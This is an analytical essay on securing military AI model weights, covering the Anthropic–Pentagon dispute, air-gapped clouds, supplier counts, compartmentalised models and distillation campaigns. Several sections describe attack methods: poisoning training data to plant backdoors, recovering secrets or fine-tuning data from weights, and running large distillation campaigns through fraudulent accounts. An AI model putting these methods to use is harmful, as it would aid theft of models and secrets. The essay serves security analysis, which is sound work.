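Anthropic's arrangement was nearly the reverse. National security users had been running Claude Gov, a dedicated version of its model, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and after that could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. A limited safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the safeguard couldn't block anything. To change the model, Anthropic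 had to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before approving it for operations.

Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's questions, which is what the Lincoln Laboratory researchers wanted from an isolated network. But its engineers, who knew the model best, could not tell if somebody was probing it for weaknesses. Whoever held the risk scores might have noticed, if they were looking for it.

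### Clouds with no internet connection

A supplier-run cloud can be air-gapped. A cloud is a pool of computers with software that lets many users draw on them as needed, and it can work without any connection outside the building. Google sells a version called Google Distributed Cloud that runs on the customer's own site. Constellation Research's *NATO to deploy Google Distributed Cloud* describes it as "a sovereign cloud in a box", physically disconnected from the internet but able to run Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the air-gapped version also includes Gemini, though not necessarily Google's full range of AI features. The air-gapped version has provisional authorisation from DISA at Level 6, according to Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

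In November 2025 Google Cloud announced a multi-million-dollar contract with NATO's communications and information agency (Google Cloud, 2025). The cloud will handle classified work at a centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, that studies the lessons of Russia's war against Ukraine. Britain's Ministry of Defence had made a similar deal with Google several months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*.

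Someone has to carry each update into an air-gapped site, and someone else should check it before installing it. Each delivery gives an attacker who has tampered with the supplier's software a chance to get in. But if the site delays updates, it falls behind the commercial version and keeps flaws that the supplier has already fixed elsewhere.

Whoever holds the encryption keys can read the stored weights. Giving the customer the keys means the supplier must trust the customer's administrators with its model, but leaving them with the supplier's staff makes the customer depend on those staff to keep the system working. Infrastructure Brief's *NATO signs Google deal for sovereign AI cloud* reports that NATO keeps operational control of its cloud. That suggests Google trusts NATO's staff a good deal, though one party can operate a system while another holds the keys.

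A supplier may build a disconnected cloud without running it, and this considerably affects protection against theft. OpenAI's arrangement depends on its people and software checking how others use the model. Behind an air gap, its people can do that only if they work inside the site. Otherwise the model sits in the customer's system, much as Claude did, and the developer relies on the customer to detect theft.

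### When the link fails

The obvious military objection is that a unit whose link has failed cannot use a model in a distant data centre. An enemy could also attack the data centre and cut off everyone who relied on it at once.

A disconnected cloud partly answers this. According to Constellation Research, customers typically use Google's product in "edge locations", a term that can mean outlying sites as well as the devices that troops carry. A rack of servers at a regional headquarters would keep working if the headquarters lost contact with home. But anyone away from the headquarters would still need a link to it, and each rack puts a copy of the weights closer to the enemy. An army that installed ten racks would lose much of the advantage of having few copies.

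Supporters of cloud-only deployment can reply that field devices mostly can't run frontier models anyway, so troops could carry small models for a few urgent jobs and consult the large one when they have a connection. This reply will weaken as chips improve and developers fit more ability into smaller models, because keeping frontier models off field devices will then deprive troops of something they could otherwise use.

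### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon also objects to suppliers having a say in how it uses their models. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The America First Policy Institute argued in court that a vendor who can withhold, alter or set conditions on access to critical technology creates an operational risk, even without intending sabotage. A supplier that runs the cloud can do all of these things.

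Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. It refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and in early March gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

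Anthropic challenged both designations but did not dispute the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors and negotiate terms (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

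On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

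The designation stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

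The majority's point about new versions would apply to any company whose closed models the military wants to keep up to date. The Pentagon let OpenAI keep far more technical control than Anthropic ever had, under a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" and ties its limits to existing law and policy. The Pentagon therefore seems to object mainly to a supplier that refuses lawful uses, and much less to one that runs the servers. That is encouraging for anyone who wants supplier-run clouds for security reasons, but a supplier that can cut off a suspected thief can use the same controls to cut off the army, so the Pentagon has to trust the supplier's promise not to.

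### Several suppliers

The dispute forced the Pentagon to replace the only model its classified work relied on. Emil Michael, the under secretary, told reporters on 10 September that depending on one model had been a mistake in any case, because the supplier might have fallen behind the frontier, according to Vincent. Palantir's Maven system had switched models months earlier, but about a tenth of the classified work was still on Claude when he spoke, a few days after the 180-day period had ended.

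That delay matters for theft as well as for contract disputes. If a foreign service had stolen Claude's weights while the Pentagon had no alternative, the Pentagon would have wanted to stop using Claude before the thieves worked out how to fool the model. The Pentagon would probably have moved faster in an emergency, but even switching in half the time would have given the thieves three months. With other models already approved and running, it could switch much sooner.

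The drawback of using more suppliers is that each one adds another set of weights, more engineers with access and more sites to guard. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this trade-off, so the best available test is a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen, independently of the others. With n suppliers, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one supplier, about 19% for four and about 34% for eight. A state that wants to use or copy a frontier model might accept any supplier's model, so it benefits from having more targets.

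A state looking for weaknesses in American military systems benefits less from there being more suppliers. If the Pentagon splits its work evenly among n suppliers, each with a 5% chance of theft per year, each theft exposes 1/n of the work. The expected share exposed per year is n × 0.05 × 1/n, or 5%, however many suppliers there are. Having several does mean that a single theft no longer exposes everything. This advantage shrinks if inputs that fool one model also fool the others, or if several models run in the same data centre, where one intruder might reach them all.

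The calculation overstates the added danger in one respect. Spies could go after the originals at Google and OpenAI even if the Pentagon were not a customer, so its purchases add only the military copies and the people who look after them as targets. But some suppliers are less careful than others, and a thief can pick the weakest. The Pentagon now relies partly on xAI, although an outside review did not accept that company's security claims.

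More suppliers also mean more vetting. Anthropic received its top secret facility clearance after an 18-month process, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and testers had to examine each new Claude model before anyone could use it in operations. If several companies each release new models every few months, the Pentagon will have to add testers or test each model less thoroughly.

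With the same invented numbers, going from one supplier to two halves the share of work that a single theft can expose. Going from seven to eight reduces that share only from about 14% to 12.5%, while the chance that at least one supplier has a model stolen rises from 30% to 34%. The Pentagon may want many suppliers so that it always has the leading model, but two or three well-guarded ones would provide most of the security benefit.

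## The case for separate defence models of limited size

Guards, air gaps and supplier-run clouds protect only the military's copy of a model. A rival can still subscribe to the commercial version and search it for weaknesses that the military copy may share. Some researchers and companies therefore propose giving the armed forces separate, more limited models, so that losing one does less damage.

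### The insulation argument

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the fullest case for separation. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker at the messaging service Signal. They think policymakers worry too much about AI helping someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and too little about surveillance and targeting, which armed forces already use AI for.

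Khlaaf and colleagues begin with training data. Commercial developers train their models partly on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. Details of where people live and what they do all day help companies sell things to them, but can also help an army find them. A model may retain some of these details, and Khlaaf and colleagues say that nobody can reliably remove them. They cite research in which making a model "forget" one person's data gave attackers a way to reconstruct it.

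An adversary can use the same models by subscribing to a closed one or downloading an open one. It can then use the model to pick out targets, or extract personal data from the model's answers. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore think keeping weights secret does little to stop targeting abilities from spreading.

They also argue that commercial models bring unvetted parts into military systems. An attacker can plant web pages for developers to collect as training data, and the people who rate a model's answers during training could be working for an attacker. Either route could create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Military engineers normally insist on traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, and commercial developers can't supply one for data and labour on this scale.

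Later research supports this last premise. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that someone who publishes a tampered open model can later query other people's fine-tuned versions of it and recover some of the fine-tuning data. In one test the attack recovered 94.9% of the users' queries in that data, but the test assumed that the attacker already knew how every query began.

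Khlaaf and colleagues conclude only that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models, partly because they doubt that separation would solve everything. A model built only for the military would still make mistakes, and an adversary who saw its outputs could still extract data from it. Khlaaf later put the point more strongly, telling DefenseScoop that commercial models pose "a much more significant safety and security threat" than purpose-built military ones.

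The premise about unvetted parts is probably the best reason for separation, since a backdoor in one popular base model could reach every military system built on it. The premise about personal data is weaker, because a rival that can already subscribe to a commercial model would keep that access after the army moved to a different model. Only removing personal data from commercial training would keep it from the rival, and Khlaaf and colleagues want this as well. They also claim that attackers can always construct inputs that work against all existing foundation models. If so, a military model built in the same way would be vulnerable too.

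### Four designs

People use "military model" for at least four different things, and a thief would gain something different from each.

The cheapest design is a commercial model that engineers fine-tune for military work. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes engineers doing this in air-gapped classified laboratories. If they start from a closed frontier model, a thief gets all of its abilities along with the military additions, whereas with an open-weight model the thief gains only the changes. Those changes can still reveal much of the data used for fine-tuning. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) recovered fine-tuning examples by comparing a tuned model's behaviour with its base model's.

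A model trained on classified data may also start from a commercial one, and a thief who stole it would get some of the secrets as well. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks could read secret documents but could not be trained on them, so the documents did not change the weights. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, admit only company staff with clearances, and try the method on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that these would be separate versions, specifically for military use.

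Engineers can also build a small model for one task. *SAMChat* (2025) describes a model with two billion weights that looks for military installations in aerial pictures. A thief would get a tool for that one job, which a rival could probably build for itself. The more serious loss would be knowledge of which sites the model misses. It found about 97 of the 203 military sites in its test, and anyone with the weights could work out what the missed sites had in common and build new missile sites with the same features.

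The fourth design is a set of models split by compartment. To save money, engineers usually keep one base model and store each compartment's knowledge in an adapter, a small file of extra weights. *AdapterSwap* (2024) uses only the adapters that a user has permission to see. FlexOlmo, described in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), has independently trained modules that an operator can include or leave out. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) activates an adapter only when a request carries the right key.

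These systems are meant to stop users from seeing what they shouldn't, but a thief who copies the whole server can load any adapter directly and bypass the permission checks. Splitting a model by compartment therefore limits what a thief can take only if each compartment keeps its adapter on its own machines.

### Recovering secrets from weights

An army that wants a model to use secret documents can store them separately and let the model read them when needed. A thief who steals only the weights then gets no secrets. If the army trains the model on the documents instead, the thief can search the weights for secrets in private, with no time limit.

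How much the thief would find depends heavily on the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model about 50 tokens (words or word fragments) from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this test every ten characters and counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

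Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, had memorised on average only about 0.6% of the passages they sampled from a large book collection. But it had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost completely, and they got a near-perfect copy by typing in the book's first few words. About 91% of its text was in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in a hundred attempts, compared with 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel.

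Repetition is a likely reason for the difference, since passages from popular books like Harry Potter appear all over the internet. A model would probably also be more likely to memorise a war plan quoted in hundreds of documents than a report filed once. Engineers could reduce the risk by removing duplicates before training, but this could miss important secrets, which tend to appear in many documents with different wording.

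A secret can be recovered from a model even if it isn't widely known. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2024) found this in *DOMBA* when they fine-tuned a small language model on film reviews and recipes, which stood in for restricted documents. They divided the texts by film or type of dish and hid a phrase of seven random words in each part, repeating it 30 times. After training on all the film reviews, the model typically rated only about one in 270 million phrases of the same length as more likely than the hidden phrase. For recipes, the figure was about one in 23,000.

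A thief can also use the weights to check guesses. Segal and colleagues replaced cast members' names that were specific to one film with decoys. An attacker who compared probabilities from the tuned model and its base model would score the real name above a decoy about 83% of the time. An intelligence service with a list of suspected agents could run the same test, and might learn something useful even if the model never output a name.

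These experiments show that the weights of a model trained on secret documents should have the same protection as the documents. Stolen commercial weights lose much of their value when a better model comes out, but revealing an agent's identity can put that person in danger for decades. The experiments don't show how much a thief could recover from a frontier model trained on real intelligence, which would depend on how often each secret appeared in the training data and how long the training went on.

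### One model or three

Such a model can also leak secrets without being stolen. Experts in the MIT Technology Review article, as summarised on daily.dev, thought the Pentagon could manage leaks to the public internet but would find it harder to stop a model from revealing one department's secrets to another. Giving each compartment its own model would help with this problem and limit what a thief gets.

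Suppose an army has three compartments, for agents abroad, submarine routes and satellites, each with its own site. It could train one model on everything, or a separate model for each compartment. With invented numbers, let each site that holds weights have a 5% chance of theft per year, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Compartments exposed by one theft | Average number exposed per year |
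|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model at one site | 5% | 3 | 0.15 |
| One shared model, copied to all three sites | 14% | 3 | 0.43 |
| Three separate models, one at each site | 14% | 1 | 0.15 |

Copying the shared model to three sites is the worst choice, because the least secure site then puts all the secrets at risk. Keeping it at one site exposes no more on average than having three separate models, but any theft exposes all the secrets. With separate models, a thief would have to succeed at all three sites to get everything, which would happen about once in 8,000 years. It would happen far more often if the same administrators or supplier looked after all three. A secret counts as exposed here once the thief can search the weights for it, though it may not be there, because a model doesn't memorise everything it trains on.

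Separation makes each model perform worse because it learns from less text. Segal and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, so lower is better. On new recipes, a model trained on all the types of dish had a perplexity of 15.6, against 27.9 for models trained on one type each. On film reviews, the figures were 41.6 and 54.2. The base model dated from 2018 and had 117 million weights. A modern base model has already learned far more about language, so separation would probably worsen its performance less.

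Segal and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this loss. They trained two models on different halves of the data, combined them so that a word was likely only if both models gave it a high probability, and got perplexities of 16.9 and 42.5. This works well against a prying user, but a thief who took both models would have weights trained on all the data.

Separate models also can't connect facts across compartments. An analyst cleared for both agents and submarines may need those connections, and could load two adapters at once. But *PermDoRA* (2026) combined adapters from different domains and found no strong guarantee of privacy. Dividing a single model after training is no easier. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general abilities without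 degrading the model.

### Controlled scaling

"Controlled scaling", which is more a description than an established term, means limiting a defence model's size, abilities and number of copies to what its task needs. Scale AI, a company that prepares military data for AI models, recommends something close to it. Its representative, Tadross, spoke of "the right model for the right purpose" in Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), and said this might be a smaller model on a laptop. Tadross's main concern was that an enemy would jam the radio link to headquarters, but using a smaller model also reduces what a thief can take.

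A smaller model can hold fewer secrets. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. The largest had 1.5 billion weights. If the same rate holds for larger models, one with eight billion weights could store at most 3.6 gigabytes, and one with a trillion about 450 gigabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits per weight for such estimates.

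This limit is too loose to protect the most damaging secrets. The names of a thousand agents take up about 20 kilobytes, which would fit easily into either model, or even into an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of at least two bits per adapter weight on one base model. At that rate, an adapter with 20 million weights could store five megabytes, or around 2,000 pages of plain text. Making the model smaller therefore limits how much a thief could get in total, but the only safe way to protect a particular name is to keep it out of the training data.

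Limiting abilities may do more good. A model for ordering spare parts doesn't need the ability to plan air strikes, and a thief can't use it to plan them if it never learned how. A rival also has less reason to steal a small model if it can download an open-weight model of similar quality. To limit copies, the army mostly has to keep track of where each one is and delete those it no longer needs.

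### What a smaller model costs in performance

Companies that build military models say that frontier models are often the wrong tool. Defense One reported their arguments in *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (March 2026). Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator who co-founded Smack Technologies, said that commercial models can't do the detailed calculations of time and distance needed to coordinate aircraft, sensors and munitions in a large attack. Jason Rathje of webAI said that defence organisations want control over the model, the data and the computers it runs on. The investor Sherman Williams argued that a model "85% as capable" that works on a poor connection is better than GPT-5 in a data centre that troops can't reach.

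All three would profit if the Pentagon agreed with them, and the article gives no test results for their products. Williams also said that start-ups like these are adapting open-source models for classified use, so their products would still contain the public components that worry Khlaaf and colleagues. The Army seems to see a gap too, since it announced Project Aria that same month to develop AI tools for soldiers' operational problems.

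Published tests give the companies some support. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, at three settings for how long the models reason. In twelve comparisons, their model won three, lost two and tied seven.

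FitzGerald and colleagues work for the company that sells the model, and they keep the questions secret. Some of the ties are also weak evidence of equal performance, because three of the four sets had fewer than 450 questions. On questions for combat medics at the middle setting, their model made 32% more errors than GPT-5, yet this counted as a tie. At the highest setting, it made about 70% more errors.

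In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only eight billion weights on American military doctrine and news. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence company, paid for most of the work. The model got 86.0% of multiple-choice questions right, ahead of a general model almost four times its size (78.1%) but behind GPT-5 (92.2%). It made nearly twice as many errors as GPT-5, though GPT-5 had helped choose which questions to keep, which may have favoured it.

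Small models do best on narrow tasks. SAMChat's total was 97 sites, against 68 or fewer for the versions of GPT-4 and Claude in the same test. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that small tuned models rival GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at relation extraction (finding how people and things in a text are connected), though the frontier models had no examples to work from. Small models can also be very cheap. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) describes a maritime intelligence model that was right 75% of the time and cut an estimated annual bill of $2.19 million to $8,400.

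The gap between small and frontier models is much larger on harder tasks. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical problems from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three small models, with roughly three to four billion weights each, mostly scored below 0.25 out of 1 for the quality of their decisions, while three closed frontier models stayed above 0.65. The small models complied with the laws of war in 31% to 38.5% of cases, compared with 85% to 92% for the frontier models. Three of the nine models, including two from the frontier group, also served as judges, so the exact scores are somewhat suspect.

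Compressing the small models to fit on field devices made them even worse. One model's compliance fell from 31% to 7.5% when Li and colleagues stored its weights at four bits each. Compression doesn't have to be this damaging, since FitzGerald and colleagues got their results with most of their model compressed to four bits.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that the gap between stronger and weaker models depends on the task. When models tried to work out where people lived from a week of their posts, the typical error was about 20 kilometres for the best model and 31 for the weakest. When they wrote software to guide a simulated drone to a parked vehicle, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80% of flights and Claude Sonnet 5 in 5%. No model could reliably handle the hardest versions of the drone task, which involved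 camouflage or evasive driving.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Anthropic tuned the weaker models for the task, so both tests probably exaggerate what an army would lose by using a purpose-built one. But the tests that favour small models mostly involve recalling facts or recognising things, and none compares a tuned small model with a frontier model on difficult planning or engineering, which is the comparison that would matter most to a commander.

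*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) recommends the opposite. Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that America's military advantage depends on having the best models, and that the Pentagon should get them before the public does and keep refining them with fresh data from the theatre of operations. New frontier models come out every four to six months, so a separate defence model could fall behind before the military had finished testing it. Elbaum's plan would also put recent operational data into the military's most capable models, which would make their weights even more valuable to steal.

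Supporters of smaller models can answer that most military work doesn't need a frontier model. A clerk who sorts maintenance reports loses little by using a model that can't design guidance software. The drone test also partly supports their case, because the frontier model wrote the software and did not have to be on the drone. An army that sent its troops small models and finished programs would still have to protect frontier weights, but in far fewer places.

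## The case that secrecy protects little because abilities can be copied

Sceptics doubt that guarding frontier weights achieves much, even if few places hold them. A rival that can't steal a model can train its own on the model's answers, or learn the ideas behind it from papers and from researchers who share them. It can also wait some months and download an open-weight model that is about as good. On this view, an army that keeps its weights under heavy security gains a short lead at most, and the security may slow its own progress.

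### How distillation works

A rival that wants to distil a model first decides which ability to copy, such as fixing software bugs, and prepares many questions that require it. A program sends these to the target model through ordinary accounts and saves the answers. The rival discards the bad answers, perhaps after running the code to see whether it works, and trains its own model on the rest, as it would on any other text.

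Suppose the target model computes f(x; w), where w is its weights. The rival trains its own model, g(x; v), by adjusting the weights v until g(x; v) resembles f(x; w) on the collected questions, without ever seeing w.

Distillation can't recover the target model's weights, even if the copy matches every answer. If someone swapped two of the target's internal units along with all their connections, the list of weights would change but the outputs would not, so no one can tell from the outputs which list the owner has. The copy can also be a different size, and a rival short of chips would probably prefer a smaller one.

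Some questions are more useful than others for copying a model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accounts tied to the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A rival can train its own model to imitate this reasoning. The accounts also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A rival can use such grades to train its model by rewarding the attempts that score well.

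Distillation does not replace the early stages of training. A rival still needs a model that already handles language, and developers typically train those on trillions of tokens. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Distillation is therefore most useful to companies that already have good researchers and a lot of hardware.

### The campaigns of 2026

Most of the public figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. In February it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, and in June it accused Alibaba of doing the same in a letter to American lawmakers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), published in Lawfare, summarises the letter. In September Anthropic gave higher figures for Alibaba, which the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported.

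| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

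The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The earlier count averages 640,000 exchanges a day and the later one about 1.6 million. Either the operators sped up over the summer or Anthropic found traffic it had missed. On the busiest day there were close to 3 million exchanges, or roughly 850 for each of 3,500 accounts, which is far more than people would type by hand.

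Copying can also start almost as soon as a model comes out. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it made development much faster and cheaper. In one recent case, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

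Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The NSA, CISA and FBI list a dozen models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025, and most of the others also came out after R1's first release in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind.

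China's embassy in Washington dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it supports export controls on chips and argues that people who see China's progress as proof that the controls have failed overlook how much of it came from American models. But Google and OpenAI made similar complaints in February, as Uren notes, and it would be surprising if all these companies and three agencies were wrong that the campaigns took place.

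It is less certain how much the campaigns achieved. The number of exchanges measures effort, but a company could collect millions of answers and gain little from them. The agencies do not estimate how good Kimi K3 would have been without Claude's answers.

### Whether developers can stop it

Uren expects American countermeasures to have little effect, because the distillers draw on a much larger grey market. People in China buy access to American models through resellers, sometimes at 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers register accounts in bulk, forge identity documents, and recruit people in low-income countries to pass checks in person. Some also sell records of their customers' questions and the models' answers, which developers can use as training data without querying the models themselves. These records presumably vary in quality, since some resellers charge for a frontier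 model but secretly send the questions to a cheaper one.

More recent evidence points the other way. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, the company said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. That would be a very large reduction, but the campaigns had grown so much that it may not be enough. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 15 million, nearly as many as the February total for all three companies. Even a hundredth would be ten times DeepSeek's count in that report. (This assumes that harvested data is proportional to exchanges. It may not be, if the new methods mainly make each answer less useful.)

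The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation, so that the copy learns less. The agencies also report that distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A developer that wrongly suspects an honest customer will give that customer worse answers.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, predicted in April that better defences would leave foreign developers with little reason to trust models built on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). No test results supported this forecast, and if distilled models were that unreliable, American companies would have less to fear from them.

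### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

A rival can also learn how a developer built its model and then build a similar one. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of R1 came from distillation, how much from ideas that had spread among researchers, and how much from DeepSeek's own work.

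*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a detailed RAND study of how ideas leak (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. An insight may fit in a sentence, and dozens of people may need to know it to do their jobs. Egress limits that would stop a terabyte of data from leaving a weight enclave do not prevent someone from revealing an insight in conversation.

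Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways insights can leak. The experts they consulted rated human spying, careless staff and weak procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. An employee may accidentally reveal something in a conference talk or a casual conversation, and the company will probably never find out.

These leaks matter most to a rival with few chips. Better algorithms have roughly tripled effective computing power each year, so a developer that learned a year's worth of improvements at once could train an equally good model with about a third of the chips. However, many of these improvements were not secret because they appeared in published papers.

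The sceptics go further than RAND. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the problem "is not intractable" and that companies could adopt the lower levels of protection now without much disruption. The top levels would be much harder because they include limits on researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Guarding the weights therefore also protects some of a company's ideas.

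### Open-weight models and falling prices

A rival that neither distils nor spies can still gain similar abilities by waiting for open models to catch up. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures, including science questions and users' ratings. Larger open-weight models, which an army could easily afford to run, presumably trail by less, so the lag at the end of 2025 was probably well under a year for a state with a data centre.

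The lag between small models and the frontier may be longer for the abilities an army cares about. Developers can tune small models to do well on public tests, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are. In the WARBENCH test of tactical decisions, models with three to four billion weights did far worse than frontier models.

Prices are falling even faster than open models are catching up. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. The cost fell faster just after a model first reached a score (66% a quarter) and about half as fast two years later. One explanation they suggest is that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors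 match it.

In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. OpenAI had also taken an o3 model to Los Alamos in locked briefcases. If someone had stolen its weights on the way, by the following summer they would have been a very inefficient way to answer science questions compared with using Luna.

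*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that prices fall by a factor of about three to a thousand each year, depending on the test and the level of performance. All these estimates are based on what customers pay, which includes the seller's profit or loss, so they are only a rough guide to what a thief would spend on chips and electricity.

The fall in price also gives the sceptics only limited support, because GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model and OpenAI can refuse to serve an enemy. Low prices show that an ability has become easy to provide, but a rival army can use it privately only once it has a model of its own. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is a better measure of when that happens.

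### A slower leader and its followers

Sceptics add that isolation slows the people who work under it, so a country might lose more of its lead to its own security measures than to theft. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals depend on copying. A company that mostly distils American models has to wait for each one to be released, so if security delays a model by two months, the copy also arrives about two months later and the gap stays the same. Security shrinks the lead mainly when rivals make progress on their own, and distillation matters less the more they do that.

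### What an isolated model still protects

The scale of the distillation campaigns is mild evidence that weights are hard to get, because a company that had Claude's weights would hardly need thousands of fraudulent accounts. An intelligence service might have stolen the weights and kept them from Alibaba, but in that case the theft has not yet helped Chinese industry much.

Stolen weights would also make distillation much easier. A subscriber usually sees only the words the model chose, while someone with the weights can see the probability of every possible next word, so the copy learns more from each question. The developer also can't make a stolen model's answers less useful for training a copy. If developers really have cut distillers' data by 90% or more, weights are now more attractive to steal.

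Outsiders cannot collect answers from a model on a classified network. An adversary who took over a user's account and typed 200 questions a day would need about two years to reach even DeepSeek's 150,000. But the adversary may not need the military version, because a commercial model with nearly the same abilities is available to anyone with a payment card and a convincing address. Isolation therefore keeps secret only the abilities that the public model lacks.

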